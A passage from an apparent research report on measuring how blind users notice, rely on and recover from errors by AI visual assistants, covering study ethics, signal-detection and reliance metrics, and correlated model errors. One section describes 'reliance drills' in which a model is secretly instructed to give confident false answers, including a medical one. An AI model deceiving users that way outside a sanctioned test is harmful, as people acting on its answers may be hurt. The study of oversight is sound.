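Researchers should plant errors only on objects where a mistake cannot hurt anyone, such as sealed tins and empty medicine packets. They should not plant them in walking directions, on the participant's own post or medicines, or in a diary study, where someone may act on a false answer before a researcher can correct it. At the debriefing, the researcher should go through each false answer, say what the object really is and let the participant handle it again. The researcher should also explain that some errors were impossible to detect, so that nobody feels foolish, and offer to delete the participant's data. If the app carried the name of a real product, the researcher should tell participants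 that its makers were not responsible for the errors.

### Deceiving people who cannot see the deception

Deliberately giving a participant a wrong answer, such as saying that a red tin is green, is more serious when the participant is blind than when they are sighted. A blind participant cannot check by looking at the tin, so they have to take the researcher's word for it, and sighted people may have abused that dependence before. The deception can also do damage beyond the study, because researchers recruit from small communities, and one person who feels tricked may put off many others.

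The argument for planting errors is that blind people already receive wrong answers every day from assistants whose makers never debrief them, and designers need to know how many go unnoticed. A false label on an empty packet is a small harm by comparison. But this justifies deceiving participants only if researchers could not find out by telling them in advance to expect errors, and often they could.

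In the open design, researchers tell participants during consent that some answers will be wrong, that the researchers chose those answers, and that participants will learn which ones at the end. People will then be more suspicious than they are at home. This suspicion would ruin a study that counted only caught errors, but it does less damage if the researchers also count how often people doubt correct answers, because they can then separate suspicion from skill. The warning may also make people try harder, so the result is best read as an upper limit on what they would notice in daily life.

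Researchers can also test whether users notice wrong answers without misleading anyone. Participants can judge recordings of someone else's conversation with an assistant while holding the object being discussed, although they have less reason to care about the result. A team with a larger budget can wait for the assistant to make mistakes on its own and have a sighted person record the correct answers. If hidden errors still seem necessary, a blind co-researcher should be able to veto any of them, and the ethics board should hear from blind people outside the team.

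### Hits, false alarms, sensitivity and criterion

Each judgement in such a test has one of four results.

| | The answer is wrong | The answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| User flags it | Hit | False alarm |
| User accepts it | Miss | Correct acceptance |

A user's *hit rate* is the share of wrong answers they flag, and their *false-alarm rate* is the share of right answers they flag. Neither rate means much alone, because someone who flags every answer has a perfect hit rate without having shown any ability to find errors.

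Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, combines the two rates into a measure of ability and a measure of caution. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is how well the person tells wrong answers from right ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the person flags right and wrong answers at the same rate.

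The *response criterion*, c, is how much evidence the person needs before flagging an answer:

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2.

A positive c means that the person is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means that they flag readily.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel each judge 40 answers, of which ten are wrong.

| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 6 of 10 (60%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
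| Right answers flagged | 6 of 30 (20%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| d′ | 0.253 − (−0.842) = 1.095, or about 1.10 | 1.282 − 0.253 = 1.029, or about 1.03 |
| c | 0.29 | −0.77 |
| Correct judgements | 30 of 40 | 21 of 40 |

Daniel is more suspicious than Ruth but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a study that reported only caught errors would misleadingly place him far ahead of her.

The count of correct judgements is also misleading, because someone who accepted all 40 answers without thinking would get 30 right, the same as Ruth. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe a similar problem in job tests that permit AI. The easiest strategy there is to submit the AI's output. They call its success rate on a question the "AI floor" and recommend estimating it before using the question. In a detection test, the easiest strategy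 is to accept every answer, which gives a floor of 75% here.

Whether Ruth's or Daniel's criterion is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If every flagged answer takes two minutes to check, Ruth spends 24 minutes and misses four errors, while Daniel spends 54 minutes and misses one. Daniel's caution makes sense for medicine labels but would be exhausting for socks. It would also be harder to keep up in daily life, where errors are rarer. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong and his rates stayed the same, he would flag 45 wrong answers and 570 right ones.

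Forty answers are too few to rank individuals. The 95% confidence interval for Ruth's d′ runs from about 0.2 to 2.0. Researchers should combine participants in a mixed-effects probit model, which estimates d′ directly as the difference in flagging between wrong and right answers. Flag rates of 0% and 100% need an adjustment because z is infinite at those values. The usual log-linear correction adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of answers, separately for wrong and right answers. It should be applied to every participant. Because it lowers Ruth's d′ to 1.04 and Daniel's to 0.85, a paper has to say whether it used the correction.

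It also has to define a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a hit as accepting correct advice and a false alarm as accepting incorrect advice. By that definition, Ruth's hit rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate is 40%. Her d′ stays the same, but the sign of c reverses, so a reader who missed the definition would mistake a trusting person for a suspicious one.

Tests of tools meant to make people more careful should also measure false alarms, which are correct answers that users judge to be wrong. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes ImageExplorer, which lets people explore a picture by touch in several layers. It made blind participants more sceptical of AI errors than captions did. Greater scepticism may mean that users are better at telling wrong answers from right ones (a higher d′) or merely that they are readier to call any answer wrong (a lower criterion). The false-alarm rate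 is needed to tell which.

### Missed errors in object recognition and spreadsheets

In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) tested 12 people aged 32 to 70 in their homes. Each used an app to identify 15 packaged products, including Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, two flavours of LaCroix, and jars of dill and oregano. They went through the set twice, and each time they said whether the app's label was right and how certain they were. The errors all came from the app itself, a small image classifier far simpler than a current assistant. It returned "Don't know" when its confidence was low.

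The app's labels were right 76% of the time, and participants caught on average 49% of the wrong ones. Each participant caught an average of 3.17 errors and missed 3.67, raised 0.83 false alarms, and correctly accepted 21.83 labels. (Hong and Kacorri use "false positive" for a wrong label that the user accepts, which is a miss in the terms used here.) Participants did not catch more errors with practice (51% in the first round and 46% in the second), although they decided faster, in 4.2 seconds instead of 6.8.

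Participants were certain or very certain in 84% of the cases where they accepted a wrong label and 90% of the cases where they accepted a right one, so their confidence was almost no help in telling the two apart. Eight of the 12 also disagreed that errors were hard to identify, which suggests that researchers can't replace this kind of test by asking people how well they spot mistakes.

The group's combined hit rate was only about 46%, but its false-alarm rate was also low, at about 4%. These rates imply a d′ of roughly 1.7 and a c of roughly 0.9. The participants were better than Ruth at telling wrong labels from right ones, but they flagged a label only when the evidence was strong. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion (c = 0), they would in theory have caught about 80% of the errors and doubted about 20% of the correct labels.

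That prediction is optimistic, because the average mixes errors that are easy to detect with errors that are impossible to detect. One participant could feel that chicken broth was more liquid than diced tomatoes, but nobody can feel the difference between Coca-Cola and Diet Coke in identical cans. Even with a lower criterion, users would catch that error only by luck. Results for detectable and undetectable errors therefore need separate rows. A test that records only the immediate judgement would also count errors that users notice later as misses. One person realised that the app had misidentified a can of LaCroix only after it called a second can apricot too.

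*I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It* (Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues, 2026) studied newer tools and more demanding work. Twelve blind screen-reader users, 11 of them totally blind, worked on spreadsheets for about two hours with the AI they preferred, usually ChatGPT. Some analysed and charted inflation figures for 162 countries, and others added formulas and formatting to a spreadsheet of 100 students' marks.

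Every participant checked the AI's work. They inspected cells, used Excel's search, sort and filter functions, asked the same AI more questions or opened a new chat, and relied on what they knew of the data. In nine cases, they gave the output to a different AI. All but one said they would ask a sighted person about visual tasks. Participants still missed about half of the visual errors, which made up 15 of the study's 18 errors and included charts with missing content, duplicated legends and cells in the wrong colour. A screen reader can read out a cell's number and formula, but it gives little sign that the edge of a chart is missing.

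The spreadsheet study included only 15 visual errors, so the true share that such users miss could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters. The setting may also explain why every participant checked, since they knew that researchers were watching them do work that had to be accurate. Hong and Kacorri asked their participants about 20 cases of someone using a particular app, and in nine the person said they never verified its output. The spreadsheet study still shows that people can check diligently and miss errors, so a study should measure both checking and detection.

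Perera and colleagues also found that people trusted accessible and reputable interfaces more, and one participant admitted agreeing when the data were wrong. Seeing the AI's reasoning steps helped ten of the 12 participants feel confident. A test with known errors could show whether it also helped them judge the answers correctly.

### Comparing several models

Many users compare apps by hand, which takes time. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, automated the comparison. Their system generated three descriptions of each picture with each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then combined the nine descriptions. One version merged them into a single text with alternatives, such as "a marble or glass or wood top". Another was a shorter summary that listed where the models' descriptions agreed,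 where they disagreed and which details came from only one model.

Fifteen blind people, six of them with light perception, reviewed descriptions of nine difficult pictures, including a map, a blurred bottle and an outfit. They heard a single description for three pictures, a plain list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the combined versions for the remaining three. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything unreliable, meaning incorrect, speculative or a matter of opinion. They knew their task was to find faults, so the study did not involve deception.

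| | Single description | List of nine | Combined versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims found | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims found | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions flagged | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Irrelevant remarks | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| All remarks per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

In the main result, people identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the combined versions as with one description. The improvement is real, but it is not a fivefold rise in the hit rate, because nine descriptions contain many more claims than one, and so more mistakes to find. Without the number of right and wrong claims in each condition, nobody can calculate a hit rate, a false-alarm rate or d′. A follow-up could ask every participant about the same 20 statements per picture, ten true and ten false,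 whichever version they had heard.

The counts are somewhat reassuring about false alarms. Of the claims that participants flagged as incorrect or speculative, 18 of 23 (78%) were flagged correctly with a single description and 91 of 104 (88%) with the combined versions, so participants flagged more claims without becoming less accurate. The fall in perceived reliability is harder to judge because Chen and colleagues chose pictures that are difficult for models, and the same fall would be undesirable on easy pictures.

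Participants looked for different things depending on whether they had one description or several. With one description, 13 of their 24 remarks concerned missing detail, and five concerned hesitant wording such as "appears to be". One woman judged a description of a chart very reliable because it contained no such wording, although it was among those with the most factual errors. With several descriptions, about 95% of remarks were based on inconsistencies between them. This also led to mistakes. For example, one participant flagged a correct statement about Romania because it appeared in only some of the models' descriptions.

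Comparing answers from different models can help users notice an error only if the answers differ, and models often make the same error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Cross-checking may therefore become less useful as assistants improve.

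Suppose a user checks answers with two apps, each wrong on 10% of questions, and each question has three possible wrong answers. If the apps' errors were independent, the second app would repeat about three in every 100 of the first app's mistakes (0.10 × 1/3). If instead the second app is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it would repeat 30 in 100 (0.5 × 0.6). For each repeated mistake, the user would hear the two apps agree and stop checking.

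Wrong answers can still go unnoticed when more models are added. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not show which one.

Those studies used text questions. Photos add another shared cause of error, because apps given the same photo all receive the same blur or cropped label. In tests by Garg and colleagues, for example, three models mistook Sprite Zero for Pepsi. Two apps may also run on the same model. Be My AI used GPT-4o when Chen and colleagues did their study, so someone who checked ChatGPT's answer with Be My AI could have been asking the same model twice. In the spreadsheet study, agreement between chats or models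 sometimes gave people false confidence. Taking a new photo from another angle or scanning a barcode is a more independent check.

Comparing answers from different apps can still help users notice errors. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a committee of vision-language models that voted on which passages of a description were hallucinated. The committee ranked first in three of the four languages in a competition, and its models tended to disagree where human annotators did. However, its models were trained specifically for this task, and consumer apps are not. Users therefore have good reason to check again when apps disagree, but agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is right. A test that lets participants consult a second app should include some errors that both apps make, and report how many participants correctly suspected an error but changed their minds after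 the second app gave the same answer.

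## Measuring trust and over-reliance

Users' trust ratings may not predict whether they act on an assistant's answers. A blind man may suspect that an app has got his shirt colour wrong and wear the shirt anyway. Another may have great confidence in the same app and still ask a neighbour to read his medicine label.

### Why a trust rating does not measure reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Reliance is *appropriate* when people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Twenty of the experiments also collected opinions, such as ratings of trust, confidence or usefulness, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that high trust does not show that reliance is appropriate. A rating sums up an impression of the whole system, whereas people accept or reject answers one at a time. For example, two people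 who know that an app is right 90% of the time might both rate their trust in it at four out of five, even though one checks the answers that came from blurred photos and catches most of the errors, while the other checks answers at random and misses most of them.

People may also rely on a system that they don't trust. A blind woman who rates her trust in an app at two out of five may still use it to read a letter because nobody else is at home.

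Trust ratings have some connection with behaviour. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) had doctors make 30 diagnoses with a simulated AI and rate their trust in it from 0 to 10 after each one. When their trust was high, the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher. But the researchers told the doctors the correct diagnosis every time, so they could adjust their trust to the AI's record. A blind person who uses an app to identify a tin at home rarely gets this feedback, and their trust may depend more on how fluent the app sounds or on the last mistake they happened to discover.

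A single question, like the one VisionPal's users answered after each diary entry, takes a few seconds and can be used to track daily changes, but people have to decide for themselves what "trust" means. A validated questionnaire contains several questions that researchers have tested together. The Trust in Automation questionnaire covers reliability, predictability, familiarity, the developers' intentions, the person's general tendency to trust machines, and overall trust. The general tendency is worth measuring at the start of a study, because someone who trusts every machine will probably rate any app highly. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and Golino, 2025) presents a newer questionnaire, validated with 1,000 people in the United States, that separates belief in a model's competence from emotional trust. Careful wording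 makes these questionnaires better measures of belief, but they don't record behavior.

One overall trust score can hide differences between tasks. In *Say It My Way* (2026), blind users generally trusted an assistant less to locate things than to do other tasks. A team should therefore ask users separately how much they trust the assistant with labels, colours and locations.

A high trust score doesn't mean that someone trusts the app too much. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) explains that calibration is the match between trust and what the system can do. A rating of "four out of five" is hard to compare with an accuracy of 70%. A more useful question is "If the app read ten labels like this one, how many would it get right?" Someone who answers nine when the app gets seven right has overestimated it by 20 percentage points.

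### The standard test of reliance

In the usual experiment, the participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then keeps or changes their own. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review used this method or a longer version of it. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used it with 249 people and a set of logic problems. Without the participant's first answer, researchers cannot tell whether someone followed the AI or would have given the same answer anyway (*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, 2024).

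The measures therefore use only *disagreements*, the cases in which the participant's first answer differs from the AI's. Srinivasan and Thomason define three of them:

switch rate = switches to the AI's answer / all disagreements

over-reliance = switches to a wrong AI answer / disagreements in which the AI is wrong

under-reliance = failures to switch to a right AI answer / disagreements in which the AI is right

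He and colleagues use two others, for which higher is better:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the participant corrects by switching / all wrong first answers for which the AI is right

relative self-reliance = right first answers that the participant keeps / all right first answers for which the AI is wrong

Suppose a sighted man names 40 garden plants with help from an AI that is right about 30 of them. He and the AI disagree on 20.

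| His first answer | AI's answer | Plants | Times he switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong, but different from his | 3 | 1 |

His switch rate is 11/20, or 55%. His over-reliance is 2/8 and his under-reliance 3/12, both 25%. His relative AI reliance is 9/12 (75%) and his relative self-reliance 4/5 (80%). Relative AI reliance is always 100% minus under-reliance, so a paper that reports both reports the same result twice. Relative self-reliance is 100% minus over-reliance only when the man and the AI never give different wrong answers, as on a question with two options.

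Researchers also calculate over-reliance in different ways. On the other 20 plants, the man's first answer matched the AI's, and for two of them both were wrong. If he kept those answers, he ended up with the AI's wrong answer for four of the ten plants it got wrong, so an older approach that ignores first answers would put his over-reliance at 40%. A formula in the review by Raees and Papangelis divides the number of right answers he changed to wrong ones by the number of disagreements, which gives 1/20, or 5%. His over-reliance can be 5%, 25% or 40% depending on the formula, so a paper has to state which one it uses.

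### When the participant has no first answer

The standard test often fails with visual questions because a blind user may have no answer of her own to compare with the assistant's. If a researcher hands her a sealed tin and asks what soup is in it, she may say she has no idea. There is then no disagreement to count, and every formula comes out as zero divided by zero.

Making her guess doesn't solve the problem, because with ten possible soups she would be right only about once in ten tries. If the AI gave ten wrong answers, her relative self-reliance would probably depend on a single tin. She would also have no reason to stick with a guess. If she accepted everything the AI told her, her relative AI reliance would be 100%.

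The standard test, which compares a participant's answers before and after hearing the assistant's, suits questions on which a blind participant has evidence of their own, such as the shape of a packet, a remembered shopping list or knowledge of the topic. For other questions, participants can't give a first answer, and researchers don't need one. If a participant had no idea what was in a tin and now calls it tomato, she almost certainly got that from the assistant. Her choice is between acting on the assistant's answer and finding out some other way.

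Some studies already measure whether people rely on an AI's answer or check it. In *Rel-A.I* (2024), people playing a trivia game either relied on the AI's answer or said they would look it up later. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) records fact-checking alongside agreement and accuracy, and *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) measures scepticism, verification and reliance as separate outcomes.

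The method below adapts the same idea for blind users. It was devised for this report, and nobody has tested it. For each answer, an observer records whether the participant acted on it without checking, checked it first, or rejected it without checking. Someone else determines whether the answer was right. Suppose a participant receives 40 answers.

| | Acted on unchecked | Checked | Refused | Total |
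|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Right answers | 18 | 9 | 3 | 30 |
| All answers | 22 | 14 | 4 | 40 |

Three rates follow from the table:

over-reliance = wrong answers acted on unchecked / all wrong answers = 4/10 = 40%

rejection of right answers = right answers refused / all right answers = 3/30 = 10%

checking = answers checked / all answers = 14/40 = 35%

She checked half of the wrong answers but only 30% of the right ones, which suggests she had some sense of which to doubt. But there were only ten wrong answers, so the difference could easily be chance, and the 95% interval for her over-reliance is wide, from about 17% to 69%.

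The observer should also record what happened after each check. If two of the five checks on wrong answers appeared to confirm them, the participant would act on six of the ten wrong answers, or 60%. The 40% reflects only her decisions to skip a check, so a better way of checking could lower the 60% without changing it.

The team needs to agree beforehand what counts as acting on an answer. Putting the tin on the soup shelf counts, but saying "okay" does not. Asking the same app the same question again, as one participant in *Say It My Way* did with colours, is a weak check and should have its own code. An observer cannot tell whether someone who feels a packet is checking the answer or just picking the packet up, so it is best to ask the participant after the task. Cases where the assistant abstains belong in a separate row.

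The setting can distort all three rates. If a friendly researcher is sitting a metre away, asking a sighted person takes almost no effort, and participants will do it more often than at home. It is more realistic to have them phone a helper who takes a minute or two to answer. The tasks should also have consequences, such as packing a bag of groceries for someone who has asked for particular items.

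### When skipping a check is reasonable

Over-reliance of 40% sounds bad, but checking everything would take so long that the assistant would hardly be worth using. It is reasonable to skip a check when

chance of error × cost of an error < cost of checking.

The severity of every outcome must be expressed in the same unit, such as the number of minutes the person would give up to avoid it. The values below are invented.

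| | Shirt colour | Medicine dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is wrong | 10% | 2% |
| Cost of acting on a wrong answer | 5 minutes | 3,000 minutes |
| Expected cost of skipping the check | 0.5 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Cost of checking | 2 minutes (video call to a volunteer) | 5 minutes (call to the pharmacist) |
| Reasonable choice | Skip | Check |

The user should check the dose even though the app is five times less likely to get it wrong than the shirt colour. Skipping the check would be reasonable only if the app misread fewer than one dose in 600 (5/3,000). The two-minute call about the shirt could also become worthwhile. Before a job interview, for example, wearing the wrong colour might be as bad as losing 120 minutes, which would make the expected loss 12 minutes.

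This rule holds only if a check catches every error. If it catches only some, the benefit of checking is the expected loss multiplied by the share of errors caught. Suppose a second app takes two minutes and would reveal 30% of wrong doses. It saves an expected 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes, so it is worth using. But an expected loss of about 42 minutes remains when the two apps agree, so the user should still ring the pharmacist.

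People seem to roughly weigh the harm a mistake could do against the burden of checking. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people relied on AI less blindly when a right answer mattered more, for instance when they wanted to avoid sending an unprofessional email to a boss. One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) did not fully trust AI with questions about medicine and planned to check its answers. But blind users can easily misjudge the chance of error because they never learn of many mistakes. Researchers should therefore estimate that chance from measured error rates for similar questions. Before the session, they can ask participants how harmful a mistake would be and how burdensome a check would be, including any embarrassment or loss of privacy.

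The rule changes which decisions count as mistakes. Suppose that, of the 22 answers the participant in the example acted on without checking, 19 were about clothes and three were about doses on dummy medicine boxes. Three of the clothing answers and one of the dose answers were wrong. The over-reliance rate counts those four wrong answers. Under the rule, she made three poor decisions by accepting the doses unchecked. Two of the doses were right, but she had no good reason to take the risk. A report should give both figures, because the over-reliance rate includes harmless errors and omits dangerous decisions that happened to turn out well.

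### Do blind users simply over-trust AI?

An early and influential view was that blind people trust AI too much. *AI and Accessibility* (2019) summarised a study in which they trusted automatic image captions even when the captions made little sense.

*Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different attitude among 20 blind screen-reader users interviewed between April and September 2024. They expected errors and planned around them. One used AI descriptions to choose photos to share online, since it didn't matter if the AI named the wrong kind of palm tree as long as he knew the picture showed scenery. He also had ChatGPT outline articles, but then read them in full "because I don't totally believe it". Another expected about half of Gemini's links to be wrong or dead, but still asked it about US national strategy because the reply gave him good keywords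 for a web search. Others didn't use AI for anything important.

They were sceptical of people too. Some said that few sighted people describe things well, and one recalled a trained Aira agent confirming an AI's mistake. The AI had said that someone's hands were on a braille book, when they seemed to be on a sheet of sweets. Tang and colleagues call this general wariness "everyday uncertainty" and argue that blind users often want an answer that is good enough for the purpose rather than correct in every detail.

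This is good evidence that blind users don't naively believe whatever AI tells them. It is much weaker evidence that they rely on AI appropriately, because interviews only record what people say they do. The participants had all used generative AI before, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks, the American Foundation for the Blind and personal referrals. At least one worked in accessibility. Newcomers may be less wary. *Say It My Way* cites earlier reports that people trust these assistants highly and accept answers unchecked until they learn the typical errors.

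Tang and colleagues also describe sceptical people who were nearly misled. One man was about to microwave a packet as a hot pie when he checked and found that it was macaroni cheese. A blind member of the research team tested Be My AI on a radiator's control panel by switching the buttons on and off and rewording his questions. He then checked with his partner and learned that the app had been describing things that weren't there, such as a green power button when the button was unlit. He had been suspicious and had checked repeatedly, but until then all his checks had relied on the same app.

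Participants in Hong and Kacorri's experiment missed about half of the wrong labels, which is compatible with the interviews. Someone can believe that AI often makes mistakes and still have no reason to doubt the answer they just heard. A different way of checking would have helped the man with the radiator more than being more suspicious, which is the solution that the term "over-trust" suggests.

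When scoring reliance, researchers should also judge whether an answer is good enough for its intended use. If the observer records "wrong tree", the man who shared the photo is counted as over-relying, even though the answer served his purpose. Scoring should still be strict when the use requires it. For example, a dose has to be exactly right, whatever the user is willing to accept.

### Reliance drills

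A *reliance drill* tests whether people notice when an AI system gets worse. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose that organisations secretly make an assistant give some wrong answers and see whether staff reject them. They compare the exercise to the fake scam emails that companies send to test employees. An organisation first decides what kind of mistake to introduce and assesses the risks. Someone then edits the answers by hand or instructs the model to mislead. In one example, such an instruction led GPT-4o mini to give a false but confident answer to a medical question that it normally got right. After the drill, the organisation repairs any harm, explains what happened, and gives more training to people who keep missing the mistakes.

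Unlike a laboratory test with planted errors, a drill takes place during ordinary work, so people are no more watchful than usual. This is the main advantage of drills, but they are poorly suited to blind people using AI at home. Hunter and colleagues call someone over-reliant if they follow the AI on a problem that they would solve better alone. That definition works for doctors, who can often diagnose a patient without AI. But a blind person cannot read a printed label without some kind of help, so they could believe every label the app misread and never count as over-reliant. A drill for blind users would have to compare the app with their other options, such as a barcode reader or a telephone call.

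Safety is a bigger obstacle. Hunter and colleagues say that an investigator must be able to stop a drill before it causes serious harm, and that some settings are too dangerous for a live drill. The maker of a photo app cannot know whether the next picture will show a sock or a bottle of tablets, and the user has no employer or colleagues to catch a mistake. Secretly making an app worse could also drive away people who depend on it, and Hunter and colleagues warn that drills may make people anxious or too reluctant to use AI.

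A safer version would be an opt-in practice mode. A blindness organisation could supply a box of sealed tins and empty packets with known contents, and the app would misdescribe some of them. At the end, it would reveal the errors and suggest how the user could have found them. Because users would know that some answers were false, the results would measure how well they can check answers, not how often they normally do. This is an untested suggestion. For workplace tools, an employer could run drills on dummy documents, provided that blind staff helped design them and nobody was penalised for missing an error they had no accessible way to find.

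### Change over weeks

Reliance changes as people gain experience, but Raees and Papangelis found that most experiments measure it in one-off interactions. In *Everyday Uncertainty*, one user felt that the models were changing almost daily, so she could not be sure that what she had learned about them would still hold. In Chen and colleagues' study of multiple descriptions, a participant recalled that Be My AI had been "really bad at numbers in the beginning" but seemed much better now. Someone who checks fewer answers after six weeks may have become careless or may have noticed a real improvement in the assistant.

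To tell these explanations apart, researchers can repeat the 40-answer test with new objects, keeping the share and difficulty of wrong answers the same. For example, the participant described earlier could repeat it in week six.

| | Week 1 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers acted on unchecked | 18 of 30 (60%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Wrong answers acted on unchecked | 4 of 10 (40%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
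| Difference | 20 points | 10 points |

She now saves time on correct answers, but she accepts twice as many wrong ones and has become worse at choosing which answers to check. If the app's error rate in daily use had fallen from 25% to 2% over the same period, her new habit might still be sensible for socks. The team therefore needs to measure the current app's accuracy on her own requests as well, and record any change of model.

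Some people give up after an error. Liu and colleagues cite a survey in which some visually impaired people said they would put a navigation aid away if it made a mistake, without deciding whether it was at fault. These users produce no further answers to score, so an average over the remaining answers would miss them. Researchers should report how many people stopped using the assistant and for which tasks.

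### Whether remedies change behaviour

An obvious remedy for over-reliance is to show users how uncertain the assistant's answers are. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people, but did not specifically recruit blind people. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on four of them. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words.

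| | No uncertainty shown | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Opened a link to check | 56% | No significant change | 32% | No significant change |
| Searched the web | 34% | No significant change | 25% | No significant change |
| Final answer correct | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

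Marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, and scoring each step made them check less, neither of which most designers would expect from a warning. Confidence in the AI and final trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so a study that used only ratings would have found no effect. The paper's two analyses of link-opening give quite different rates for the group that saw scored steps, so the direction of the change in checking is more reliable than its size. Checking less without a significant loss of accuracy might even count as saving effort. But none of the displays solved the problem, since about a third of final answers were wrong in every group.

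These displays used bars, diagrams and colour, and spoken versions could have different effects. Wording may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but…" reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

Other kinds of help also have mixed effects. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. For a photographed label, the closest equivalent to a source might be the exact words the app has read, which the user could compare with what they remember. A tutorial tested by He and colleagues showed people their own mistakes. Those who had overestimated their ability then relied on the AI more appropriately,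 but those who had underestimated it did worse. The tutorial had no effect on trust ratings.

Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI give reasons why its answer might be wrong when the user's latest trust rating was high, and reasons in favour of the answer when the rating was low. Together with forced pauses, which reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance, these explanations affected people's decisions as well as their opinions. This would be hard to copy in an everyday app, because the researchers could not predict trust accurately from how people used the system, and few users would want to give a rating after every photo. A forced pause is also more of a nuisance to someone who already has to listen to the whole answer.

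Users can give low ratings to designs that reduce over-reliance. Liu and colleagues cite research on a visual task in which people least liked the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company choosing by satisfaction would have rejected those designs. Users don't always dislike such measures. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 14 of the 15 blind participants preferred learning how several descriptions differed to getting only one. But they were only looking for faults in the descriptions, so the study does not show whether knowing the differences would have changed how they acted.

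A test of a remedy for over-reliance among blind users should therefore record what they do, separately for right and wrong answers. Suppose the participant who checked five of ten wrong answers and nine of 30 right ones tries two spoken warnings. With either warning, she checks three more wrong answers than before, but she also checks three more right answers with the first and 15 more with the second. At two minutes a check, those extra checks of right answers take six minutes with the first warning and 30 with the second. Her trust rating might still fall by the same amount with both.

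## Measuring recovery from errors

A warning that makes someone check an answer is only useful if they can then correct the mistake. Suppose a blind man asks an app how long to heat a pie and hears "45 minutes", but the box says 15. He has to notice the error, identify its cause, try to fix it, confirm that the fix worked and return to his cooking. He might think 45 minutes sounds long for a small pie, suspect that glare on the box caused the error, tilt the box and take another photo. If he then hears "15 minutes", he can check that against the maker's website before setting the timer. If a study records only whether he heated the pie properly, researchers can't tell which of these steps gave him trouble.

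### A measure for each step

The measures below are a synthesis, not a published scale.

| Step | Evidence that the user has done it | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | Says that something is wrong, or stops to check | Errors noticed / all errors |
| Identify the cause | Names the actual cause when asked | Correct diagnoses / errors noticed |
| Attempt a repair | Takes a new photo, rewords the question, undoes a change | Successful repairs / repairs attempted; extra turns and photos |
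| Confirm the repair | Checks the result without relying on the assistant's word | Repairs that worked / repairs the user believes worked |
| Return to the task | Carries on from the point where the error occurred | Time lost; tasks abandoned |

Time lost is how much longer a task takes after a wrong answer than after a right one. If people normally need 70 seconds to get a cooking time and this man needs 190, the error added two minutes. Researchers can count extra turns, photos and requests for sighted help in the same way.

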